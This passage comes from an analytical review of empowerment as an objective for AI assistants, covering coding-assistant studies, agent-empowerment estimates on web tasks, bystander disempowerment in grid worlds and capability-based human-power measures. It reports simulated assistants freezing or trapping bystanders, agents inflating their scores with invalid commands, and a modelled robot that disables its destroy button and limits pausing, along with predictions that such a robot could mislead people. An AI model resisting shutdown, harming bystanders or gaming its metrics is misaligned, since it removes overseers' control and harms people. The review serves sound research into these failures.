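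The deletion figures are harder to interpret. Participants deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion from Empower, but this may be because its suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted 22% of Empower's text and 16% of the other assistant's. In the questionnaire, though, 17 of the 18 said they had to delete Empower's work less often.

The study's main weakness is its choice of comparison, which a larger study would not fix. Empower differed from the other assistant in its training, in how often it made suggestions and in how long they were. People might have been just as pleased with an assistant that made as few suggestions, of the same length, at random points. The study would have needed to include such an assistant to test whether stopping at decisions matters.

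The published results also don't include how many participants solved their problem with each assistant, or how quickly. Preference and acceptance rates can't replace these measurements. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers worked faster with the larger of two CodeLlama models but accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller model, though that difference was not significant. Nor did anyone measure whether Empower's users had more influence over the finished program, which the method is meant to protect.

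### Decisions larger than a token

Ellis and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for agents that carry out whole tasks, acting whenever they can predict what the person would do. Many programmers now delegate whole tasks, and the decisions they care about are often larger than the next few words of code. They also care about learning. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A student writing a first loop may want to type it themselves, even if everyone else would write the same code.

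*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) takes a different approach to keeping programmers in charge. Its assistant works with the programmer on an explicit list of design decisions and ties each one to a specification of how the code should behave. This takes more of the programmer's attention than cutting a suggestion short, but it can bring up a choice the programmer would have missed, even one that is easy to predict.

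### Measuring the empowerment of language agents

Empower uses its bound to select training text and never calculates anyone's empowerment. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated effective empowerment directly, but for the agent rather than the person. They wanted to evaluate web-browsing and software-tool-using agents without having to write tasks and check the answers. They hypothesized that agents with more empowerment would do better on average across many goals.

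EELMA takes the difference between two matching scores, one that accounts for the agent's action and one that doesn't, as ESR does for a person's action. The new difficulty is that the states are text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a program that counts strings would treat them as two states. EELMA therefore uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and learns the scores from these lists. The difference is exact only under ideal training, so an estimate can be too high or too low, and can even be negative, which true mutual information can't be.

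Song and colleagues checked EELMA on a grid game with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Both games are small enough to count every outcome, and EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When another model rephrased the descriptions in the grid game, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting strings. The results for the rephrased Tower of Hanoi are inconsistent. One comparison gives a typical error of 0.13 bits, but another gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true average is 0.295.

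In these games, empowerment rose and fell with performance. When the researchers stopped an agent from reasoning in writing before it acted, its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and its scores fell too.

### Empowerment and success on websites

The researchers then compared four models, all now old, on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. In three of the four domains, the correlation between empowerment and discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing in fewer steps, was 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, an online shop, they found no relationship. With all the domains pooled, the correlation was a modest 0.39, but simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, reached at most 0.16.

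The link between estimated empowerment and task completion is weaker. The table gives estimated empowerment in bits and the percentage of tasks completed for three of the models.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11.1% | 0.51 bits, 14.4% | 0.38 bits, 12.2% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 4.7% | 0.71 bits, 14.2% | 0.39 bits, 17.1% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9.3% | 0.46 bits, 14.8% | 0.36 bits, 17.0% |
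| Shop | 0.50 bits, 15.5% | 0.69 bits, 12.8% | 0.55 bits, 15.0% |

GPT-4o had the most empowerment in every domain but the highest success rate only in GitLab. On Reddit, o3 completed the most tasks but had the least empowerment. It took more steps than GPT-4o, which lowered its discounted reward. The high correlations therefore depend partly on a reward that favours speed, and each comes from only four models.

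Some agents had influence that did not help with the task. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the copy of Reddit in 40% of its attempts, mostly for the real Reddit. It saw many different pages as a result, which raised its empowerment without helping it. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest models had the most empowerment because they invented invalid commands. Each command produced its own error message, so the models did control what they saw next.

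Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access to more of its surroundings. They removed the automatic login from the shop administration site, so the agent had to find a password on another page and enter it. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. Valid login entries had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The researchers suggest monitoring agents for such jumps in estimated empowerment, since nobody has to list the worrying actions in advance. But a jump shows only that an action opened up new possibilities, and this agent had to log in to do its job.

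EELMA measures what an agent can do to its surroundings, and Song and colleagues note that it doesn't capture indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. A coding agent that freely rewrote a project could score highly even if its user had lost track of the code. To measure the user's remaining control, one would have to treat the user's instructions as the actions, the resulting program as the later state, and the agent's responses as part of the channel between them.

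## When helping one person takes control from another

An assistant that gives its user more control changes surroundings that other people use too. Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant keeps booking the few good meeting rooms in advance. The manager gains flexibility, but the rest of the team struggles to find anywhere to meet, even though the assistant has no information about the team's plans and no aim of disrupting them. This example comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which four researchers at the University of Washington published in November 2025 and have since revised. They use the term "bystander" for anyone who shares an assistant's surroundings but is not the person it serves.

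Three of the four researchers had come to the problem through caregiving. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out that empowerment is an attractive objective because a carer often wants to increase someone's autonomy in general, but that family members and other carers are usually around too. Ordinary chatbots also affect people who don't operate them. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants built for one user and found 118 distinct risks to the user or other people, including mixing up speakers and revealing one person's information to another. The Washington researchers wanted to measure how much control a bystander loses, which is harder to see than these risks.

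### Measuring the loss

Their measure uses effective empowerment. If the assistant follows policy π, the bystander's effective empowerment in state s is

E_B(s; π) = I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | s),

where A₀, …, A_{H−1} are the bystander's next H actions and S_H is the state that follows them. For example, a person who steps in one of four directions or stays put, each equally often, has the familiar 2.32 bits on open floor when H = 1. At the dead end of a corridor, four of the five actions leave the person in the same place, which reduces the figure to 0.72 bits. If someone pushes a box into the corridor behind them, it falls to zero.

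The assistant also affects which states come up, so the researchers add up empowerment over a whole run, with less weight on later steps:

J_B(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ E_B(S_t; π).

Bystander disempowerment is the difference between this total under a reference assistant and under the trained one:

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π).

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random.

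Earlier researchers studying side effects usually asked which states remain reachable. The Washington researchers argue that this can miss a loss of control, because a state may remain reachable only through someone else's actions. If a person can leave a room only when an assistant happens to open the door, the corridor is still reachable, but the person no longer decides whether to go there.

### What depends on the reference

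Whether an assistant has taken control away depends on what it is compared with, and these tests use an unusual baseline, an assistant that acts at random. People in the tests can't move boxes, so a bystander who starts out trapped behind one needs the assistant's help. A random assistant will sometimes free them by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves them alone counts as disempowering them, even though they are no worse off than they would be with no assistant.

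The table compares a random reference with an assistant that does nothing.

| What the trained assistant does | Compared with a random assistant | Compared with an inactive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the exit of a bystander who was free | Loss | Loss |
| Leaves a trapped bystander trapped | Loss | No change |
| Disables the bystander, but less often than a random assistant would | Gain | Loss |

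Doing nothing also has problems as a reference. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a system driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. Acting at random would be no better. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) discusses two other options. One compares the present with the agent's starting state, which penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. The other compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent judged this way has no reason to undo its own side effects. If it opens a front door and wind could then knock over a vase, it receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door again.

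The measure also compares two averages, so gains in some runs can cancel out losses in others. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but half of those treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, and count only the losses as harm. The difference in average outcomes is then benefit minus harm.

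In these terms, D_B is harm minus benefit, so an assistant that shuts a bystander in on half of its runs and opens a new route for them on the other half could score zero. Separating harm from benefit would require predicting how the same run would have gone under the reference, including every chance event in it, which a simulator can do but an assistant in an office can't.

Another possibility is to set a minimum level of control that everyone should have. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts a person as harmed only if they are worse off than under some alternative and also below a default level of utility, and acknowledges that the verdict depends heavily on that level. A similar rule for control might let an assistant take away some of a bystander's options but not their ability to leave the building.

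### When trade-offs add up to a loss

The researchers also prove a theorem about when D_B is positive. Let Q_B(s, a; π) be the total empowerment that the bystander can expect if the assistant takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Let V_B(s; π_ref) be the total if the assistant follows the reference policy from s onwards. The bystander's loss from action a is

ℓ(s, a) = V_B(s; π_ref) − Q_B(s, a; π),

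and the user's gain is the corresponding difference with the sign reversed:

g(s, a) = Q_U(s, a; π) − V_U(s; π_ref).

An action is a trade-off if the user gains at least δ_U and the bystander loses at least δ_B, both greater than zero. The next quantity, η, measures how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does:

η = Σ over s of d(s) × max(0, π(T|s) − π_ref(T|s)).

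Here T is the set of trade-off actions in state s, and d(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits counting for less. Finally, ε is an upper limit on what the bystander gains from everything else the trained assistant does. According to the theorem, if

η × δ_B > ε,

then the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

In the proof, the bystander loses at least δ_B from each extra trade-off, or at least η × δ_B in total, and gains back at most ε. For example, ignoring the discount, suppose the assistant makes five visits to states where it takes a trade-off action 80% of the time and a random assistant would do so 20% of the time. Then η = 5 × 0.6 = 3. If the bystander loses at least half a bit from each extra trade-off, the total loss is at least 1.5 bits, so other gains of up to 1 bit can't make up for it. The size of the user's gain doesn't affect this calculation.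 The definition includes it to explain why an assistant that serves the user would choose such actions.

The bystander's gains have to be measured before deducting any losses the assistant causes later. Suppose a random assistant would leave the bystander with a total of 10 bits. The trained assistant opens a door, after which a random assistant would leave the bystander with 20 bits. The trained assistant then partly blocks the doorway to help the user, which removes 9 bits and leaves the bystander with 11. If the gain from opening the door is measured in the same way as ℓ, with the later blocking already deducted, it is only 1 bit. The condition then holds, since 9 is greater than 1, and predicts disempowerment, even though the bystander has 11 bits instead of 10. The gain minus the loss equals this 1-bit increase only if the gain is counted as the full 10 bits from opening the door, before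 the blocking.

Even with that correction, the theorem describes what a loss consists of but can't be used to predict when an assistant will cause one. The researchers point to bottlenecks that the assistant can control as the situations to look for, such as a corridor that both people need and a single box can block. They ran simulations to find out how often such losses happen.

### A grid with three agents

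Disempower-Grid is a set of small grid worlds. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant, along with walls and boxes that neither person can move or walk through. The user and the bystander each head for their own goal. Someone who reaches a goal scores a point and gets a new goal on another open tile. Neither person's score depends directly on the other's, so any conflict between them comes from sharing the space.

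The assistant has one of four levels of ability:

| Setting | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|
| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push boxes next to it |
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around and push or pull boxes next to it |
| Move Any | Move any box on the grid by one tile, without having a body |
| Move Any and Freeze | The same, and stop the bystander from acting for four steps |

The first experiments used hand-made layouts with the user trapped in a corner. In one of them, an assistant trained to empower the user pushed a box to the right, which freed the user but closed off the hallway where the bystander stood. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back, but it did neither because its reward did not depend on the bystander. When it could only push, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.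 Significant disempowerment occurred at all four levels of ability with each of four objectives that do not use the user's goal.

The researchers had designed these layouts to show the effect, so the results could not show how common it is. The revised paper therefore adds 400 layouts generated by a program. It also compares the empowerment objective with one labelled "goal inference", which is a misleading name because the researchers gave this second assistant the user's goal. Its results show what happens when an assistant has the user's goal without any inference errors.

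Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistants' abilities, while assistants that pursued the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. Both the 27% and the 96% come from the setting where assistants could freeze people. Even with only 100 layouts for each objective, that gap would be about 14 standard errors, which is too wide to be due to chance. The difference between 27% and the 31% that empowerment assistants reached in another setting, however, is within the standard errors. The results therefore don't show that being able to freeze people makes an empowerment assistant safer, but they do show that the rate of harm doesn't always rise with ability.

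The lower rates are hard to interpret on their own. A layout counts if the bystander's estimated empowerment falls at all. Even if an assistant had no real effect on the bystander, random errors in the estimates could still make up to half of the layouts count. A rate of 49% or 56% could come from many serious losses or from many negligible ones. Comparing the objectives is more informative, since the same errors affect both.

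The program's estimate is also narrower than the definition, because it varies only a person's first action, chooses the remaining actions at random and records the state three steps later. On an empty grid with five equally likely moves, a person's three actions together carry 4.25 bits about where that person ends up. The first action alone carries 0.71 bits, because the random steps that follow obscure most of its effect. The estimate detects a blocked exit right beside the bystander better than lost access to a distant part of the building.

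### Four ways to lose control

The researchers looked at individual runs to see how the losses came about, and describe four mechanisms.

An assistant with a body can stand on the bystander's goal. The bystander then walks up to the goal, can't enter it, and may stay there because its policy has no way to ask the assistant to move. Du and colleagues saw something similar when their goal-inferring assistant put a block on its own user's goal.

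An assistant can also create a bottleneck. In the hallway example, the box was harmless until the assistant pushed it onto a tile where it blocked the passage. The user may gain very little from the move, but the assistant has no reason to choose another tile for the box or to put it back.

Some bystanders start out trapped, and the assistant leaves them there while it works for the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with one that acts randomly. Compared with an inactive assistant, it causes the bystander no loss. Many people would still object to the failure to help if pulling a single box aside would free the bystander. But calling it disempowerment groups it with shutting someone in, and the published rates do not separate the two.

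Finally, an assistant with the power to freeze can freeze the bystander. A freeze lasts four steps and the estimate covers only the next three, so by this measure a bystander has no control at the start of a freeze.

### Why knowing the goal led to more freezing

Assistance through empowerment was supposed to avoid the harm of guessing a user's goal wrongly. The generated layouts point to a different danger, in which an assistant has the right goal and treats other people as obstacles to it. In one hallway, a bystander heading to their own goal may delay the user, and freezing the bystander elsewhere clears the path. The assistant also loses no reward for freezing someone needlessly, which may partly explain why the rate reached 96%.

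The researchers suggest that empowerment assistants did less harm because the program computed the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. Someone who moves at random is seldom in the way for long, so freezing them hardly changes the user's estimated control. The simulated bystander actually had a destination and could be in the way much more often, but the assistant's reward did not reflect this.

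If this explanation is right, the lower rate comes from a poor response model, and the empowerment objective itself does little to protect the bystander. With a more accurate model of the bystander, the assistant could tell when that person was about to block its user, which could give it a reason to use the freeze. In the hand-made layout with freezing, the empowerment assistant learned to freeze the bystander increasingly often during training, and more freezing was associated with higher empowerment for the user.

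The random reference may also have lowered the 27% figure. If the random assistant chooses from the same actions as the trained one, it freezes the bystander too. If freezing is one of ten equally likely actions, the chance of at least one freeze in the last four steps is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, so the bystander is unable to act about a third of the time. A trained assistant that froze people a quarter of the time would then count as an improvement. This also makes the 96% figure more worrying, because those assistants did worse than a reference that already disables people by accident.

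### People who never respond

Neither person in the simulation adapts to the trained assistant. In an earlier version of the paper, the user and the bystander learned to reach their goals while a random assistant moved around them, and the researchers then fixed both people's policies before training the assistant under test. The bystander had therefore practised only with the random assistant, which served as the reference, and this could make the trained assistant look worse.

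Real bystanders would respond, though this would not always reduce the harm. Someone whose exit keeps getting blocked might complain or push the box aside, but they might also stop using that part of the building. The measure would then show little further loss, even though they had given up a place they used to go, because they would spend their time where the assistant did not bother them. The small grids probably exaggerate the harm, because a single box can cut off a large share of a small grid, while most buildings have a second way out.

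### Rewarding the assistant for both people's control

The simplest remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. The researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, though they expected this not to solve the problem. They tested it on 110 variations of the hand-made hallway layout, which differed only in the positions of a key and the goals. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The other four each had a goal in the hallway, which prevented the assistant from pushing the box there.

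With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts (p < 0.001) and did not change significantly in the rest (p = 0.10). An appendix to an earlier version of the paper gives the reverse split, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55. The changes were small, with empowerment ending 2.08% above its level with a random assistant in the layouts where it rose and 0.59% below that level in the others. The joint objective therefore mainly prevented a loss. All the layouts share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they amount to one situation tested many times, and the p-values do not apply to other floor plans.

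With this protection, the user's reward was significantly lower, and the bystander's significantly higher, than with an assistant that served the user alone. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whose assistant it is. A hospital might accept it for a robot that works in a ward, but someone who bought an assistant to help them get around might not.

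An agent can preserve other people's control with little delay to itself when it has room to go around them. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof trained a simulated robot to cross a space shared with five people. Its reward combined reaching its own destination with the empowerment of the people nearby. The robot took 10.9 seconds on average, compared with 10.6 for a robot trained with a leading method, which had learned that people would step out of its way. The people took 9.1 seconds instead of 10.7, as fast as when they could not see the robot and so made no detours for it. The robot had no user to serve, and the space had no corridor that only one person could use, so a slightly longer path avoided most of the conflict.

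A plain sum also rewards the assistant for helping the bystander, which is more than avoiding harm requires. It can neglect its user in order to open more doors for someone else. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, describe a reward that avoids this. Their agent has a list of value functions V, each of which scores how well someone else could do from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. When it finishes its task in state s′, having started in s₀, it receives an extra reward proportional to

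Σ over V of P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)).

The minimum caps the reward at the starting level. If another person's prospects fall from 10 to 6, the agent loses 4 points, but it gains nothing if they rise to 14. A separate weight, called the caring coefficient, sets how much this term counts relative to the agent's own task.

The same cap would work with a bystander's empowerment in place of V, and the assistant would have no incentive to divert effort from its user once the bystander was as free as before. The assistant would still need to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as more people share the space. Its designer would also have to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's. A cap at the starting level also doesn't help anyone who had little control to begin with. If the bystander was behind a box when the assistant arrived, the assistant could leave the box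 there without any penalty.

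## Why control over outcomes is not the ability to reach goals

An assistant that empowers people doesn't need to know what they want if extra options help with almost anything they might want. Jacob Cannell makes the boldest case for this in an online essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). People's long-term goals differ, but nearly all of them are easier to reach for someone who is alive, well informed, rich and influential, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Cannell concludes that a safe AI can do without a detailed model of human values, and that it would be little harder to build than an AI that sought its own empowerment. The selfish AI would have to predict the future, find itself in the prediction and estimate how much it could do there, and the altruistic one would make the same estimate for people.

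In replies to readers, Cannell puts the claim in a formula. Let V(wₜ) be how good the world is at time t by a person's own values, and P(wₜ) how much power the person has then. As β, the weight carried from each step to the next, approaches 1,

the plan that maximises Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ the plan that maximises Σ βᵗ V(wₜ).

The essay doesn't prove this, but Cannell uses it to answer the usual counterexamples. The copilot hovered instead of landing because it was maximising empowerment over a short horizon. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after landing, a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land.

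Several readers objected that an AI that wants people to have power will not want them to use it up. Cannell concedes that the formula covers only the long-term part of what people want, and that it fails for someone who wants to die. The word "almost" in his title allows for a learned model of short-term wishes, such as an expensive meal. One commenter raised a different problem by imagining a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person has enormous influence but is unlikely to get a universe they like.

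Cannell accepts that plain channel capacity overstates how much control a person has. Some strings of characters you could type today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and channel capacity includes that control even though you don't know which strings they are. A realistic measure would count only what a person could work out how to do.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

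Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure with this limit built in, and revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They start from a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

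C(s, g) is 1 if s meets the goal g, and otherwise it is γ times the average of C over the possible next states.

This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced a little for each step of delay. It is zero if the course of events ends without success. Individual power then combines all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, two certain goals contribute 2 to the sum, while ten goals that each have a 40% chance contribute a total of 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. Without the exponent, the ten uncertain goals would contribute 4 and the two certain ones would still contribute 2.

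*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives this form from requirements that the measure should meet.

| Requirement | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Goals count alike, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which is better | The measure depends on a sum over goals |
| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | Such a goal contributes zero |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Contributions grow faster than capability |
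| Delaying all goals equally never changes which of two situations is better | Each contribution is C^ζ |
| Power over two unrelated situations adds up | The measure is the logarithm of the sum |

The requirements don't fix the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly for symmetry. With ζ = 2, a person who faces k equally likely outcomes and can't affect them has −log₂ k bits, the negative of what full control would give. But the preference for reliability is a value judgement, and someone who would rather have many long shots could reject it.

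### What limited rationality changes

To compute C, the robot needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal. In the 2025 version, the modeled person partly follows habits and social norms and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so.

This changes how many options a robot should offer. Suppose each of k options meets a different goal and the person has β = 3, which makes them about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. The table uses ζ = 2.

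| Options offered | Chance of picking the one wanted | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

Empowerment always increases with the length of the menu, but individual power is highest at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 here. Heitzig and Potham present this as a robot that avoids overwhelming people, but at that length the person gets what they want only about half the time. When ζ = 2, this is true for any fairly rational person, because a more capable person gets a longer menu.

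The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong input 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, their capability for getting the right action out of two is 0.891 when the robot obeys immediately and 0.964 when it asks for confirmation once. A second request lowers it to 0.958, since the person may also make a mistake while confirming.

Binding commitments raise capability too, because people plan better when they know how a robot will react. The 2025 version strengthens the robot's incentive to make them by modelling people as expecting the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive and not for realism. The response model is therefore partly a tool for shaping the robot's behaviour, which could conflict with using it to predict people.

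### From one person to many

Unlike an assistant that serves only its user, this robot counts everyone on its list, bystanders included. The power of all of them together is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξ I),

where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is about −0.09. Three requirements do most of the work here. Adding an all-powerful person must change nothing, delaying everyone's goals equally must not alter the ranking, and shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one must be an improvement.

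Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last choice between two options, which is 1 bit. No gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for the loss of that choice, but gains to two others can if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2. ξ would have to be about 20 to keep gains to a million others from outweighing one person's loss.

The sum also falls when a person is added. One person with 1 bit gives P = 1, but two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. A robot comparing futures with different populations would therefore favour the smaller population, unless people who have died stay in the sum with no power. This question of population ethics already arises with two people, although Heitzig and Potham expect such questions to come up in very large settings.

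Finally, the robot looks ahead:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of ( Σ over future times u of γᵣᵘ 2^(−η P(sᵤ)) )^ρ.

Here γᵣ gives later times less weight, η penalises periods of low power, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The requirements on time and risk also allow neutral or opposite attitudes, but Heitzig and Potham chose the averse forms because they want a robot that smooths out power and reduces uncertainty. The robot is more likely to take actions with higher L, but it doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure omits something important.

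### Predicted behaviour, good and bad

Besides asking for confirmation and making commitments, Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow helpful social norms and usually to divide resources equally. Their informal predictions also include less welcome behavior. The robot might mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would make them coordinate badly, or do research that only it can understand and so gain more power than it gives people.

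They did analyse whether the robot would let a person switch it off. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because pressing the button would end its help for good. A pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because pausing the robot is one of the person's possible goals, but each pause removes the robot's help. In their simulation, that help is worth 10 bits, and the robot leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to use it less than about 9% of the time.

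That threshold looks far too high. The proof scores power I as −I^(−ξη), but the objective uses −2^(−ξηI), which penalizes a loss of power much more. With the objective's formula and ξη = 1, the limit on the chance of a pause is about 1/(2ᵈ − 1) for help worth d bits. The robot therefore allows less pausing the more useful it is. It always allows pausing if its help is worth 1 bit, but only up to about a third of the time at 2 bits and 0.1% of the time at 10 bits.

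The only experiment is small. A robot shared a grid with one person who stood behind a locked door, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Heitzig and Potham did not run an empowerment-maximising robot for comparison. Such a robot might well have done the same, since opening the door also increases the number of places the person can reach.

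### Four quantities in order

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) works out how the two measures relate. Heitzig helped devise individual power, so the assessment is not independent, but its results are theorems that readers can check.

They first replace the version of empowerment in which a person fixes every action in advance. Their person can watch what happens and react. Ordinary mutual information would then mistake reacting for influence, so they use directed information:

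I(A → S) = Σ over t of I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

At each step, directed information measures how much the actions so far help predict the next state, beyond what the earlier states already predict. The robot that waved after seeing each card scores zero, because its waves don't help predict the next card. Empowerment is then the largest directed information that any way of acting and reacting could produce.

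The new quantity in the middle is goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the course of events that results. It measures how much an observer who sees only the events could learn about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is the directed information under the person's actual behaviour. It is a form of effective empowerment, so it can't exceed empowerment. Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The two are equal if the goal fully determines how the person acts in each situation. Otherwise, randomness in the person's actions can make goal revelation lower.

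The floor comes from an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people often reach their goals, this guess is often right, and someone who often guesses right can't be very uncertain. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a number. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can both be met,

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I / N,

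h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e, and the floor is zero when e exceeds the error rate of blind guessing. With two goals, a 90% chance of reaching either and ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.531 bits. With ζ = 2 it drops to 0.30. More individual power therefore guarantees more goal revelation, but a high value further along the chain guarantees nothing about the quantities before it.

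### A board of useless toggles

In the first counterexample, a person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and a board of seven toggles. The goal is always to enter a particular room, and the person has three steps. The robot can either open the rooms and freeze the toggles, or let the toggles work and block the rooms.

With the toggles working, the person can flip one of the seven or leave them alone at each step, which gives eight distinguishable actions. Over three steps, that makes 8³ = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps and then stays there, or can remain in the hub throughout. That makes 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the toggles and leaves the person unable to reach any goal. Goal revelation is 0 bits with the toggles and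 2 bits with the rooms.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply this criticism to assistants such as AvE and ESR. It fits ESR less well, because ESR uses effective empowerment. A person who only ever tries to enter rooms has no effective empowerment while the toggles are working, so ESR would make the mistake only with someone who played with the board.

### Whether a longer horizon helps

If Cannell is right, the mistake should disappear as the robot looks further ahead. This is easy to test with the general formulas for m toggles, N rooms and T steps. Empowerment is T log₂(m + 1) for the toggles and log₂(NT + 1) for the rooms. Part of the difference comes from counting whole sequences of events, so the table also gives the older version of empowerment, which counts only final states.

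| Steps | Toggles, whole course (bits) | Rooms, whole course (bits) | Toggles, final state (bits) | Rooms, final state (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.32 | 3 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.36 | 7 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 300 | 8.65 | 7 | 2.32 |

A longer horizon makes the problem worse. If the robot counts whole courses, the toggles' lead grows without limit. If it counts only final states, the lead stops growing once the person has time to set all seven toggles, but it never shrinks. When there are only two toggles and the robot counts whole courses, it correctly opens the rooms if it looks one step ahead. At two steps the choices tie at nine courses each, and from three steps on the robot prefers the toggles.

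Cannell could fairly reply that these rooms are dead ends, whereas money, health and knowledge lead to further options. Suppose each room opens onto four more, and so on. If we count only final states, the person can reach 85 places in three steps, which is 6.41 bits, compared with 6 for the toggles. After ten steps the rooms give 20.4 bits and the toggles 7, so the long horizon now gives the right answer. If we count whole courses, the toggles still score higher, because they offer eight choices at every step and the rooms offer five.

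So the argument from long horizons also assumes that useful options multiply faster than useless ones. That is plausible for wealth but doubtful for many other things a person can affect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. With a million useless toggles instead of seven, even the branching rooms would need about half a million steps to match them.

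### An interface that gives people the wrong thing

The second counterexample is about goal revelation. A person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. When it fails, the outcome looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal in 90% of cases and nothing about it in the rest, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

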